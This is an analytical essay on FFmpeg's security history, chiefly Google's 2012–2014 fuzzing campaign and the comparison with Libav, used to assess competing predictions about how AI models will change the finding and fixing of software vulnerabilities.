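# What FFmpeg's fuzzing record predicts about AI-driven vulnerability discovery

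## FFmpeg, fuzzing and how a bug gets from discovery to repair

FFmpeg is a free, open-source set of libraries and command-line tools for reading, converting and playing audio and video. Fabrice Bellard started it in 2000, and several generations of contributors, many of them volunteers, have extended it since. Its developers say on the project's About page that it supports everything from "the most obscure ancient formats up to the cutting edge", and many of its bugs come from supporting so many formats.

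FFmpeg reads media mostly through two of its libraries, libavformat and libavcodec. Libavformat contains demuxers, which open a container file such as an MP4 and separate the sound from the pictures. Libavcodec contains decoders, which expand each compressed stream into a form a screen or loudspeaker can use. Both demuxers and decoders are parsers, meaning code that turns a structured file or stream into data a program can use, and FFmpeg has hundreds of them.

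Most media players and video-conversion systems, including the VLC player, run on FFmpeg, according to Kempf (2026) in *FFmpeg 9.0*. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, by Google employees Jurczyk and Coldwind, also lists the Chrome browser among the products that use parts of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, that nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg.

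When somebody opens a malicious attachment, or uploads a malicious clip to a site that converts it, FFmpeg parses bytes that an attacker chose. FFmpeg normally works out the format from the file's contents, so the attacker can also influence which parser runs. A decoder for a forgotten video game can therefore endanger a company that has never knowingly handled such a file, unless the company left that decoder out when it built its copy of FFmpeg, as Jurczyk and Coldwind advised. The damage can range from a crash to the attacker's code running on the machine, as Debian, a Linux distribution that packages FFmpeg, warned in a 2026 advisory.

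These parsers break partly because they are written in C. A parser takes numbers from the file, such as a picture's width or the length of a block, and uses them to reserve memory and to calculate where to read and write. C does not check that the result falls inside the reserved memory. The programmer has to write each check, and a program that is missing one usually still works correctly on well-formed files. Jurczyk and Coldwind observed that different people had written FFmpeg's parsers, "typically with varying security awareness", often for complicated proprietary formats.

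The amount of such code also keeps growing. By Kempf's count, version 9.0, from August 2026, contained more than 2,200 changes by over 160 people and added almost 85,000 lines. Version 9.1 followed in November, and OpenNET's *Выпуск мультимедиа-пакета FFmpeg 9.1* (2026) lists decoders for several more formats, including Panasonic's raw camera files. FFmpeg's developers say that with this much code touching untrusted data, security issues are "unavoidable".

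### Three ways to fuzz

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, attributes the technique's popularity to its simplicity, its low barrier to entry and its long record of finding real flaws.

In an invented caption format, the first byte gives the length of the caption and the text follows, so a valid file might hold the number 5 and then HELLO. The parser reads the 5 and copies the next five bytes to the screen. If the 5 is changed to 200, the file still holds only five letters, but a parser that doesn't check the length copies 200 bytes, and 195 of them come from whatever is next to the caption in memory. To prevent this, the parser only has to check that the stated length is no larger than what remains of the file. Fuzzing finds places where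 a programmer forgot this check, and it doesn't require anyone to read the code.

The simplest fuzzer alters files at random by flipping bits, swapping bytes or cutting off the end. This works very well on the six-byte caption file. If the fuzzer replaces one byte with a different random value, about one attempt in six exposes the bug, because it picks the length field one time in six and 250 of the 255 possible replacements are too large.

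Real formats are harder to fuzz. Suppose the parser looks for a caption only after the four-letter label CAPT, and the starting file has no caption. Even a fuzzer that randomizes the right four bytes will produce the label only about once in 4.3 billion attempts (256 to the fourth power), so in practice it never reaches the faulty code.

A better choice of starting files solves this particular problem. Before fuzzing begins, a tool records each sample file's coverage, meaning the parts of the program that the file causes to run. The testers gather files until the collection, called the seed corpus, covers as much of the program as they can manage. If one of those files contains a caption, the fuzzer already has the label and only needs to damage the length field. Jurczyk and Coldwind used this method, making quite crude alterations to carefully chosen files. But the fuzzer doesn't use the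 results of one attempt to guide the next, so a format missing from the corpus mostly goes untested.

Coverage-guided fuzzing also measures coverage during the run. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. If the caption parser checks its label one letter at a time, a file with a C in the right place gets slightly further than any file before it. The fuzzer keeps that file and alters it until the next letter, A, is also right. Finding all four letters this way takes four searches of about 256 attempts each, roughly a thousand in all, instead of one search of 4.3 billion. If the parser compares all four letters in a single step, a partly correct label reaches no new code, and the fuzzer needs other help. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google began in 2016, continuously fuzzes open-source projects, including FFmpeg.

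Coverage is still only a proxy for finding bugs. Suppose the caption parser fails on the seventy-thousandth caption because a counter overflows. A file with one caption already runs every line of that parser, so adding more captions doesn't increase coverage, and nothing steers the fuzzer toward a file long enough to trigger the bug.

### How anyone notices the error

The 195 stray bytes in the caption example may not cause a crash. If they belong to the same program, the screen shows some garbage and the fuzzer records a successful run. A sanitizer exposes the bug by stopping the program as soon as it misuses memory.

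The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, places forbidden zones around each block of memory and adds checks to the program's reads and writes, so the program stops at the first access to a forbidden zone and the tool reports the line at fault. In *AddressSanitizer*, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) measured an average slowdown of 73%, and LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now gives a factor of two as typical. Testers generally accept the slowdown. The tool detects only errors that occur during a given run, so a clean run is weak evidence about inputs nobody tried.

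AI systems start from the source code. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a language model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs something to test the guess, and revises it. In the caption parser, such a system could notice a copy with no comparison before it and build one file to test it, where a fuzzer would make a great many blind attempts. Being able to run the program matters about as much as reading the code. *SWE-Test* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find an input that makes a program reach a chosen point in its code. Across seven configurations, they succeeded 36.4% of the time when they could see the results of their attempts and 19.3% when they could not. Sanitizers help here too, since a model can invent a plausible flaw that does not exist. Using AddressSanitizer to check an earlier model's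 findings, Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, and all were real.

### One bug, seven stages

Suppose the caption bug is in FFmpeg and someone's machine has just hit it. At this point there is a file and a crash, or perhaps only a suspicion if an AI found the bug. In its public tally of the flaws its models find in open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis as a "candidate".

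The next step is triage, which means checking whether the finding is real, new and serious before anyone repairs it. A fuzzer may produce hundreds of files that all expose the same missing comparison, and somebody has to recognise them as one bug, which is harder than it sounds. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of findings reported to maintainers because many had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

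The finder then reports the bug, normally in private so that attackers don't learn of it first. The report usually starts the disclosure window, the time the finder allows before publishing the details, often 90 days. Someone on the project then has to read it. In *ffmpeg security issue mailing list* (2017), Michael Niedermayer quoted another contributor's 2015 warning that bugs on the private security list will never get fixed if nobody subscribes to deal with reports. Niedermayer led FFmpeg from 2004 until 2015 and still handles much of its security work. A reply from the maintainer makes the bug "acknowledged" but doesn't commit anyone to fixing it by a particular date.

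A patch for the caption bug would be one line long, but other patches take more judgement. In August 2025 Niedermayer repaired an arithmetic error that OSS-Fuzz had found in the decoder for OSQ, an audio format, and noted that the change "may fix or break" certain files. He could not tell which, because none of his sample files used that part of the decoder.

A patch to FFmpeg's development version fixes the bug only for people who use that version. FFmpeg also supports several older releases, and somebody has to copy the fix to each of them, which developers call backporting. In *CVE #s security fixes and backports*, Niedermayer (2025) described five security problems that contributors had posted on the public bug tracker. FFmpeg's developers had fixed them, but the fixes were missing from release 6.1 until an outsider asked why, even though the flaws were public the whole time.

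FFmpeg doesn't control the last stage, in which users install the release. Version 9.1 came out on 20 November 2026. A week later, Debian's security tracker listed 42 flaws in versions before 9.1. All 42 were still open in Debian's development branch, and 40 were open in its current stable release, where the security team had marked them "postponed". Only a week had passed, but the previous stable release still had open flaws with numbers from 2023. Products that include their own copy of FFmpeg are updated on separate schedules, and the same tracker has an entry for an FFmpeg flaw in Google Chrome.

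Until the patch is merged, the bug is part of the disclosure backlog, the findings that someone knows about but nobody has fixed. It matters in practice whether the bug is waiting for the finder to check or report it, or for the maintainer to fix it.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities, CVEs and commits

Published totals may count bugs found, confirmed or fixed, and these numbers can differ widely. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), an AI system that also uses coverage-guided fuzzing, found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. The maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23.

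The units also differ. A bug is any defect, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends partly on the code around it. In FFmpeg's H.264 decoder, a harmless defect from 2003 became a vulnerability in 2010 when developers rearranged the code. It also depends on who is judging. The severity guideline that FFmpeg (2026) adopted in March rates the impact of a crash as low, because FFmpeg often runs as a single short job that someone can restart. Someone running a service that processes live streams all day might rate it higher. The terms of FFmpeg's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, exclude denial of service and count several flaws with the same underlying cause as one.

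A CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability. In practice it exists because someone requested it, and that person need not belong to FFmpeg. Google assigned *CVE-2025-9951* (GCVE, 2025) to a flaw in the JPEG 2000 decoder, and whoever registered the five CVEs from release 6.1 did not tell FFmpeg's security team. Debian's list includes CVEs for memory leaks and divisions by zero, which the bounty would probably not pay for. The security company AISLE reported 21 valid findings in FFmpeg, but only 6 received CVEs. A count of CVEs can therefore be higher or lower than the number of serious flaws, and finding out by how much requires going through the entries.

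Commits, the recorded changes to the source code, are the easiest thing to count, but they may also be the easiest to misread because they don't correspond one-to-one with vulnerabilities. Niedermayer (2026), in *web/security*, updated the list of security fixes in June. It shows two commits for CVE-2025-9951, while CVE-2023-6602 and CVE-2023-6604 share one. It also marks three CVEs as having "never affected a release", meaning that the developers removed the flaw before any official version contained it. Backporting adds more commits, since each copy of a fix to an older release is a new commit for the same bug. The thousand fixes of 2012–2014 are commits, so it would be meaningless to compare them with AISLE's 6 CVEs and conclude that fuzzing was nearly two hundred times as productive.

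A fairer measure is yield, the number of new, distinct, confirmed bugs per unit of effort (machine time, money or runs). AI systems have only a short record on FFmpeg, but fuzzing's longer one may help predict their yield. Fuzzing's yield may have fallen towards saturation, the point at which more effort with the same method finds almost nothing. If that happened because FFmpeg was running out of bugs, AI's yield may fall too. If fuzzing was only running out of bugs that altered files can reach, a method that starts from the source code could still find many others. Repair is harder to scale than discovery, because a finder can rent more machines, but each confirmed bug still needs someone who understands an old parser well enough to change it without breaking support for existing files.

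## The 2012–2014 campaign and its thousand fixes

Google's campaign began with a flaw that Tobias Klein had found by reading FFmpeg's source code. In December 2011, Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind, two security engineers at Google, took an interest in Klein's book *A Bug Hunter's Diary*, which describes the flaw. It was in FFmpeg's demuxer for 4X Media, a format from old computer games, and it let an attacker write any value to any place in memory. The mistake spanned a few consecutive lines in a file of fewer than 400 and wasn't hard to spot. Jurczyk and Coldwind reasoned that if such a short, simple parser had a serious hole, the rest of FFmpeg, then more than half a million lines long, probably had many others.

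Google wasn't the first to fuzz FFmpeg. In September 2011, a tester called fenrir sent the project's developers the logs of a small fuzzing run in a message titled *Fuzzing ffmpeg (demuxers/codecs)*. The run used FFmpeg's own test files and a free fuzzer called zzuf. Google could fuzz FFmpeg on a far larger scale, and it had just practised on another program.

That program was Adobe's Flash Player. Google's *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes how the company's engineers downloaded 20 terabytes of Flash files from the web. They spent a week on 2,000 processor cores reducing these to about 20,000 files that together ran as much of the player's code as the full set. They then spent three more weeks damaging those files and collecting the crashes. The FFmpeg campaign had much the same design.

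### Seven thousand files, crudely altered

FFmpeg was a convenient target because a tester could exercise a parser by passing a file to the command-line program. Sample files in obscure formats were already on the internet because FFmpeg's developers needed them for their own tests. AddressSanitizer had also just become available. Its makers had found four bugs in FFmpeg using only undamaged files, which suggested that damaged files would expose many more.

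Jurczyk and Coldwind collected about 7,000 files, mostly from FFmpeg's test suite and the MPlayer project's public archive. Later they added more exotic ones from the web. They judged the collection by how many of FFmpeg's basic blocks it reached, meaning stretches of code that always run from start to finish without branching. Once satisfied with the total, they altered the files by flipping bits, swapping bytes and cutting off the ends, fed the results to FFmpeg and saved whatever crashed it.

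The first round took about a week and uncovered around 130 distinct problems. Some were failed assertions, where the program deliberately stops because a built-in check has failed. Others were much worse, such as writes past the end of a block of memory. If 2,000 cores ran for the entire week, each problem took about 2,600 core-hours to find. But in Google's shorter announcement of the campaign, Jurczyk and Coldwind wrote that they had started with some 500 cores and grown to 2,000 later, so the figure could be as low as about 650.

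It is also unclear how many of the 130 were dangerous. The authors' "personal feeling" was that 10% to 20% of the problems were easily exploitable, or 13 to 26 of the first batch, but they said nobody had formally confirmed this. The same percentage may not apply to the thousand fixes that followed, because the later rounds may have turned up a different mix of problems.

Some of the people fixing the bugs didn't sort them this way. Luca Barbato, a volunteer on Libav, which had split from FFmpeg, argued in *Security fun* (2013) that crashes, failed assertions and memory leaks are all security issues because Libav's users have different concerns. The maker of a media player fears an attacker taking over the machine, while a company converting uploads may have already isolated the converter and care more about one bad file stalling the queue. Barbato concluded that the developers had to fix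 everything.

Jurczyk and Coldwind used coverage to choose the campaign's starting files but didn't report using it to guide the run itself. The method they described is therefore simpler than coverage-guided fuzzing, which is how the campaign is commonly described. This fits the dates in a history of Google's work. *The Evolution of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns* (Arya, 2022) places bit-flipping on selected files in 2009–2010, sanitizers in 2012–2013 and coverage-guided tools in 2014–2015. The FFmpeg campaign started simple and became more sophisticated as Jurczyk and Coldwind adjusted how much of each file they damaged and sometimes fitted the damage to the file's internal structure.

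This matters for any prediction based on the campaign, because its yield fell when it was running out of bugs that a fairly crude method could find.

### Falling rounds

After the first week, Jurczyk and Coldwind ran several dozen more rounds over two years, with similar computing resources. Each round typically produced fewer crashes than the one before.

They didn't publish the number for each round, so nobody can fit a curve to the decline. The decline is still informative because they were improving their files and alterations throughout, which should have raised the numbers.

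Crash counts don't reliably track the number of bugs, though. A single mistake near the start of a popular parser may cause hundreds of crashes in one round, and once it is fixed the count falls steeply although FFmpeg has only one bug fewer. A fix can also raise the count, by letting the next round reach code that the fuzzer had hardly tested. *Effective file format fuzzing* (Jurczyk, 2016), a talk on his methods, lists among the practical problems a program that keeps crashing in one easily reached place, since few files get past that bug.

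The first round found 130 problems, and FFmpeg ended up with more than 1,100 fixes. If each fix corresponds very roughly to one problem, almost nine-tenths of the fixes came after the first round, an average of about 28 for each of the 35 later rounds. Even if the second or third round found fewer problems than the first, concluding that FFmpeg was nearly free of bugs would have been a serious mistake.

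The method eventually stopped finding new bugs in FFmpeg. In May 2015, while Debian was deciding whether to ship FFmpeg or Libav, Reczey (2015), in *Re: Select provider of libav\*, libraries*, forwarded an email from Jurczyk to Debian's multimedia team. Jurczyk wrote that after tens of rounds there were no bugs left in FFmpeg that he and Coldwind could find "using our current input corpus and mutation algorithms". The saturation he described was specific to that corpus and those algorithms.

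The fixes had been slowing down before that. In the same email, Jurczyk quoted an older message in which he had counted 1,318 patches after about three years of fuzzing. If he made that count around the end of 2014, FFmpeg had been adding about 17 a month since January of that year, compared with 49 a month during the first 23 months. He reported 1,493 in his 2016 slides. Both of these counts come from a slightly looser search of the commit log than the original one, and he didn't explain the additional 175. Some may be fixes for old findings that FFmpeg took over from Libav. Others may come from new files, new techniques or new code.

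In the same talk, Jurczyk said that when somebody has already found many bugs in a program, one can assume either that they found them all or that a program so buggy must contain more. In his experience the second assumption worked surprisingly well, and FFmpeg was one of his examples. But all his examples are programs where it worked, and a talk about successful fuzzing would tend to leave out those where it didn't.

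New code also kept introducing bugs. By January 2014 Libav's developers had received more than 1,600 crashing files from Google, and over 240 of them broke a decoder for HEVC, then a new video standard. Barbato gave these figures in *Security & Fuzzing* (2014), a post under his blog name, lu_zero. He also wrote that Google tested new code, such as a decoder for the VP9 format, before Libav merged it. Reviewers had spotted a couple of problems and zzuf some more, and Google's system found twice as many.

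### What 1,120 is a count of

Jurczyk and Coldwind got their headline number by searching FFmpeg's commit history for lines that contained both their surnames. Developers who fixed one of their findings usually added a line to the commit crediting them. On 10 January 2014 the search returned 1,120 lines. One such credit line, preserved in FFmpeg's *New commits on branch release/0.7*, is for a fix that Michael Niedermayer made on 25 January 2012. A decoder for Kega Game Video, a format for recording video games, had reserved too little memory for a list of positions, so he increased the amount.

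The two authors called these "fixes to bugs". On the same day, The Next Web's *Google says it has helped fix over 1,000 bugs in FFmpeg* (2014) called them bugs, and the number of fixes has been easy to confuse with the number of bugs since.

Commits and bugs don't match one for one, and Google's work on Flash shows how much a count can shrink between crash and repair. Adobe reviewed about 400 distinct crash signatures and identified 106 security bugs. It found more duplicates while fixing those, and the update it shipped contained about 80 code changes, a fifth of the number of signatures. FFmpeg's 1,120 is a count of fixes rather than crashes, so it isn't inflated in this particular way.

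Libav also complicates the count of fixes. It forked from FFmpeg in 2011 after a bitter dispute, meaning that a separate group began developing its own copy of the project. The two still shared much of their code, and FFmpeg regularly merged Libav's changes. According to the authors' table of contributors, Niedermayer wrote 750 of the 1,120 commits. Most of the other 370 came from Libav's developers.

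If Niedermayer fixed a bug in FFmpeg in March and a Libav developer fixed it differently in October, FFmpeg's history would contain two credited commits for one bug after it merged Libav's version. Jurczyk and Coldwind gave no figure for this overlap. In the extreme case, where Niedermayer had already fixed the bugs behind all 370, FFmpeg would have had about 750 separate repairs. The true number is probably between 750 and the full commit count, but there's no good way to narrow that range without going through the commits.

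Fixes copied to older releases probably didn't inflate the count, though, because a search like theirs covers one line of development at a time, and they pointed readers to the main one.

### One fix a day

The two copies of Jurczyk and Coldwind's post differ on how many of the commits were Niedermayer's. The text on Jurczyk's website credits him with "at least 650", but the table on the same page lists 750. On Coldwind's website, the text matches the table, with "at least 750". The table is almost certainly right, since its rows add up to exactly 1,120 and Jurczyk and Coldwind attribute about 350 commits to everyone else.

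Both 650 and 750 commits are consistent with their remark that he averaged one a day. Twenty-three months is about 700 days, so the rates would be 0.93 and 1.07 a day, weekends included. He was also doing most of the project's other work.

At 1.07 fixes a day, the 130 problems found in the first week would have taken him about four months to fix. So already in 2012, even with bit-flipping, finding bugs took far less time than fixing them. The backlog stayed manageable because later rounds found fewer problems and he kept fixing them for two years.

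Each repair could take a while because a fuzzer provides a file and the place where the program broke, but the cause may be somewhere else. Barbato compared the quick repair to putting duct tape over a hole in the ceiling without checking the roof. He wrote that a volunteer may settle for the quick repair after an hour in a debugger. Sorting the incoming files by format and checking them by hand was tedious, so Libav's developers used scripts, some of them his.

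Jurczyk wrote in 2015 that FFmpeg had fixed every issue they had found, even the least severe, "in a timely manner", but he gave no figures for how long the fixes took. Even at an average of one fix a day, some bugs could have waited months while Niedermayer fixed easier ones, so the record is better evidence of how many bugs he could fix than of how quickly he got to any particular one.

### Libav, which got many of the same bugs

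Libav is close to a natural experiment. It started with FFmpeg's code and bugs, and the same two people at Google reported problems to both projects. By January 2014, only 413 Libav commits credited them.

| Commits crediting Jurczyk and Coldwind, January 2014 | FFmpeg | Libav |
|---|---|---|
| By Niedermayer | 750 | 50 |
| By everyone else | 370 | 363 |
| Total | 1,120 | 413 |

Apart from Niedermayer's work, the two columns are nearly the same. FFmpeg was ahead by 707 commits, and he accounts for 700 of them.

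This makes Libav look more negligent than it was, because its developers started late. Barbato wrote that until 2013 Niedermayer had been the only person outside Google with access to the crashing files. The Libav developers could read his patches, but they often disagreed with his solutions and found it hard to tell from a patch what had been wrong. In their post, Jurczyk and Coldwind mention reporting to Libav only "during the last several months", while FFmpeg had been working on the findings for 23 months.

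Barbato worked through most of the files quickly once he had them. In August 2013 he said he was down to the last 200 of over 3,000. In January 2014 he said he had received over 1,600, with fewer than 300 still waiting for a fix. He didn't explain why the two totals differ. He said the remaining files involved some of the oldest and ugliest code in the project.

Libav also didn't need all of FFmpeg's fixes, because it supported fewer formats and some of the bugs were in code it didn't have. Reinhard Tartler, who maintained Libav for Debian, made this point in the 2015 debate. He added that Libav's developers took the time to understand a problem and fix it in the best place, where one change might remove several instances of it. A project that works this way would need fewer commits to fix the same number of bugs.

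These arguments explain part of the gap, but there is good evidence that much of it was real. Jurczyk and Coldwind also fuzzed Libav directly, and in 2015 Jurczyk wrote that hundreds of the bugs they had found still affected it. These were crashes in Libav itself, so missing formats can't explain them. Late access to the files can't fully explain them either, because the gap kept growing after Libav's developers had the files. In Jurczyk's later count, FFmpeg had gained 198 fixes since January 2014 and Libav 47.

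In the same debate, FFmpeg contributor Andreas Cadhalpun pointed to a flaw that made a decoder for Bink, a video format used in games, read past the end of its memory (Cadhalpun, 2015, *Select provider of libav\*, libraries*). FFmpeg had fixed it three years earlier, but Libav still hadn't. He called Libav's careful approach commendable but said it was rather bad if the patches then didn't arrive in a reasonable time. According to a Debian Wiki page written by supporters of the switch, the flaw was still in Libav on 2 June 2015, exactly three years after FFmpeg's fix, and Libav later repaired it.

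The same page quotes Moritz Mühlenhoff of Debian's security team, who seems less partisan, since he said he could live with either project. He said Libav fixed several flaws only after he got the crashing files from Niedermayer and ran them on Libav. The test required only a copy of Libav built with AddressSanitizer. He blamed a lack of people at Libav and "a general animosity" between the two projects.

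Libav was still short of files in July 2016, when Diego (2016), in *Re: Security support for libav in Debian Wheezy*, told Debian that he had been held up trying to get Google's samples and had only some of them. He then found that he could copy many of the fixes without the samples, and called the search for them "a bit of a wild goose chase". He hoped to manage one to three fixes a week for the old version that Debian still supported.

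### Is Michael replaceable?

Corbet (2015) reported in *Why Debian returned to FFmpeg* that Debian had announced the switch back in July 2015. Security was one of the main reasons. Tartler didn't oppose the move in the end, but in *Select provider of libav\*, libraries* (2015) he worried about relying on Michael Niedermayer, whom he called a de facto full-time developer. "Is Michael replaceable?" he asked. Tartler wrote that Niedermayer had been working on FFmpeg more or less full-time for over 15 years and most likely wouldn't do so forever.

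Cadhalpun posted commit counts to answer this worry, but they tend to support it. The counts, which Corbet reproduced, cover all commits since September 2014, not only security fixes. Niedermayer had made 1,831. The next developer on FFmpeg's list had made 294 and worked on Libav, whose changes FFmpeg was merging. Without Niedermayer and the four leading Libav developers, the rest of FFmpeg's top fifteen had made about 1,070 commits, compared with about 1,160 for Libav's own top fifteen.

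Commits are a poor measure of effort, but the comparison suggests that without Niedermayer, FFmpeg would have had about as much development capacity as Libav, which was leaving hundreds of known bugs unfixed. The success of Google's campaign therefore seems to have depended on one man being willing to spend two years on its findings. For someone deciding where to send a thousand bug reports, how many people work on a project may matter less than whether one of them will put that much time into fixing the bugs.

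But two projects are too few to establish that. They differed in when they received the files, how they thought a bug should be fixed, and how well they got on with the people sending the reports. Any of these differences could have slowed Libav down even with a maintainer like Niedermayer. The comparison also doesn't show how many reports Niedermayer could have handled. He kept up with the findings Google sent, but those were becoming scarcer, and nobody tested what would have happened if they had doubled every few months.

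The number of fixes also doesn't show that Niedermayer's fixes were good. Barbato and Tartler both thought that some of them patched the code where the program crashed without correcting the cause. If they were right, later fuzzing should have hit some of the same mistakes by another route. In 2015 Jurczyk and Coldwind were no longer hitting any. That is some evidence in Niedermayer's favour, but only for bugs that their files and the changes they made to them could reach.

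### "Fuzz clean"

The thousand fixes didn't immediately restore FFmpeg's reputation. In *Reintroducing FFmpeg to Debian*, in August 2014, Debian developer Russ Allbery welcomed the fuzzing but said FFmpeg's past record was bad enough for people to stay wary for some time. He wanted to see a substantial improvement that lasted. He said the same of Libav.

Jurczyk said the campaign aimed to remove the "low hanging fruits", so that finding a security flaw in FFmpeg would no longer be trivial for other people. This aim did not include stopping attackers with better tools or more patience.

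In their January 2014 post, he and Coldwind hoped that they would one day be able to call both FFmpeg and Libav "fuzz clean", meaning that the projects would withstand simple alterations of most publicly available sample files. Neither had reached that point, and until both did, the two researchers advised people not to open untrusted media with either one. For anyone who had to, they recommended privilege separation, which means running the parser in a process with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over can do little.

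## Four predictions about AI bug-finding

By 2015 Google's fuzzing had stopped finding new bugs in FFmpeg, and the project had fixed everything Google reported. People can draw very different predictions about AI from this record. Some expect AI to run out of bugs too. Others expect new methods and new code to keep supplying them. Others think the supply hardly matters because too few people are available to fix the bugs. One can also argue that AI differs too much from fuzzing for the comparison to be very useful. These views overlap, and Anthropic's staff have argued for parts of several.

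### The backlog runs down

Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for the Firefox browser, makes the most confident case for this view in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. Firefox's developers had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities that they found with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that also found old flaws in FFmpeg. "The defects are finite," Holley wrote, and he expected that developers could now find them all. His argument needs four premises:

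1. A program contains a finite number of defects.
2. AI can find every kind of defect that a skilled person can find.
3. No important defects lie beyond the reach of a skilled person, because people designed the program so that people could understand it.
4. Developers remove defects faster than they add them.

If these are all true, AI finds a large backlog once and then finds less and less.

Holley based the second premise on Mozilla's long experience of studying top security researchers' work. His team had found no category of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos couldn't. For the third premise, he reported that the team hadn't seen a bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. He rejected the idea that later models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because Firefox is "complex, but not arbitrarily complex".

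Both observations are about kinds of bugs, though, and a model that can find every kind may still miss many individual bugs. After someone points out a bug, it's also easier to believe that a person could have found it. We can conclude little from the premise that defects are finite, because a million is also a finite number. The important quantity is the number of remaining defects relative to the number AI can find in a year.

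In his 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin guesses that Mythos, together with earlier models and fuzzing, probably found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He argues that nobody had ever searched most of that code for vulnerabilities, and that severe ones are often easy to spot for anyone reading the right lines. He makes exceptions for a few kinds, such as errors that depend on precise timing. He infers that no later model will find as many old vulnerabilities as Mythos did.

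That inference is safer for neglected code than for FFmpeg. Suppose a program started with 100 severe flaws, fuzzing found 60 and Mythos found another 15. Three-quarters of the flaws would then be known, in line with Chauvin's estimate, but the remaining 25 would outnumber the 15 Mythos found. So in a heavily fuzzed program, a later model could find more severe flaws than Mythos did, even if Chauvin's percentage is right.

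Older studies suggest that the supply of vulnerabilities in software can shrink, but slowly. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been there at the start. In a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment said that newer data did show depletion, but that it began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004) also found that the decline in the two operating systems with the longest records was much slower than earlier research had found. Finding vulnerabilities took far more human work then, so AI might compress the same decline into a few years.

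Carlini and colleagues expect language models, like fuzzers, to benefit defenders more than attackers "eventually", after a transition that "may be tumultuous". When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. But fuzzers have since become a basic tool for defenders, through services such as OSS-Fuzz.

This prediction is about who benefits, and defenders can benefit from a tool without exhausting the supply of bugs. But the authors also expect defenders to use AI to fix bugs before new code ships, which would support the premise that developers will remove defects faster than they add them. Holley notes in a footnote that the opposite could happen if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it, and the bugs in that code become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding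 them.

### New methods and new code renew the supply

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) that whether the US government should repair the vulnerabilities it discovers or keep them to attack others depends on how plentiful vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, every repair deprives some attacker of one. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones, so repairs do little to limit attackers.

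Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but "not uniformly distributed", since some are much easier to find than others. Tools that remove whole classes of easy ones therefore still help a great deal. People also tend to find the same vulnerability at about the same time. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

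Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, wrote in *The Undiscovered* (2015) that removing one vulnerability out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of 6,000 "has no detectable value". Geer leaned towards thinking vulnerabilities were sparse. In a 2014 speech that Kill Screen reproduces, he proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market and publish them all, because he believed they were "scarce enough for this to work". He added that software written by machines might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

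*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further than saying vulnerabilities are plentiful, arguing that any modern software in use always contains more vulnerabilities. A 2016 post on the blog Errata Security proposed a compromise, "vulns are sparse, but code is dense". People can clean up one project with hard work, but programmers elsewhere add new vulnerabilities.

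For AI, the argument for renewal goes roughly like this:

1. Bugs differ in how easy they are to find, and a bug that is hard for one method may be easy for another.
2. Each method runs out of the bugs it is good at finding long before the program runs out of bugs.
3. People keep developing new methods, including new AI models.
4. Programmers keep adding code, and some of it is faulty.

Geer suggested testing the density of flaws with a method biologists use to count frogs. Suppose a biologist catches and removes 78 frogs from a pond, then hunts for the same length of time again and catches 57. The catch has fallen by about 27%, so the first 78 were probably about 27% of the frogs, and the pond started with roughly 290. For software, patches can be counted instead of captured frogs. If patches keep coming at a "relatively constant hum", Geer wrote, flaws may be too dense for repairs to reduce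 them.

By this test, the falling number of bugs found in each round of Google's campaign suggests a limited supply, but the test assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch. Someone who never searches the deep end of the pond will also see catches fall, and will underestimate how many frogs it holds. The same problem applies to fuzzing FFmpeg, because Google's crude alterations could hardly reach some of the code.

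There is fairly good evidence that each human searcher stops finding bugs before the software runs out of them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme ten times as old therefore received about 40% as many valid reports per week. If this slow decline continued indefinitely, the total number of discoveries would never level off, and it would grow by about half each time a programme's age doubled.

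Individual researchers' discoveries tailed off much faster. Within any one programme, a researcher's tenth discovery was only a little over a quarter as common as a fifth. Across all the programmes together it was about half as common, so researchers did better by moving to another programme. Programmes also did better by attracting new people. The number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person brings "a unique combination of skills and mindset" and can't easily change it.

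However, the study measured reports over time and had no data on the hours spent searching. Part of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes. In the study's simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Programmes with more bugs may also attract more researchers, which would make newcomers look more productive than they are.

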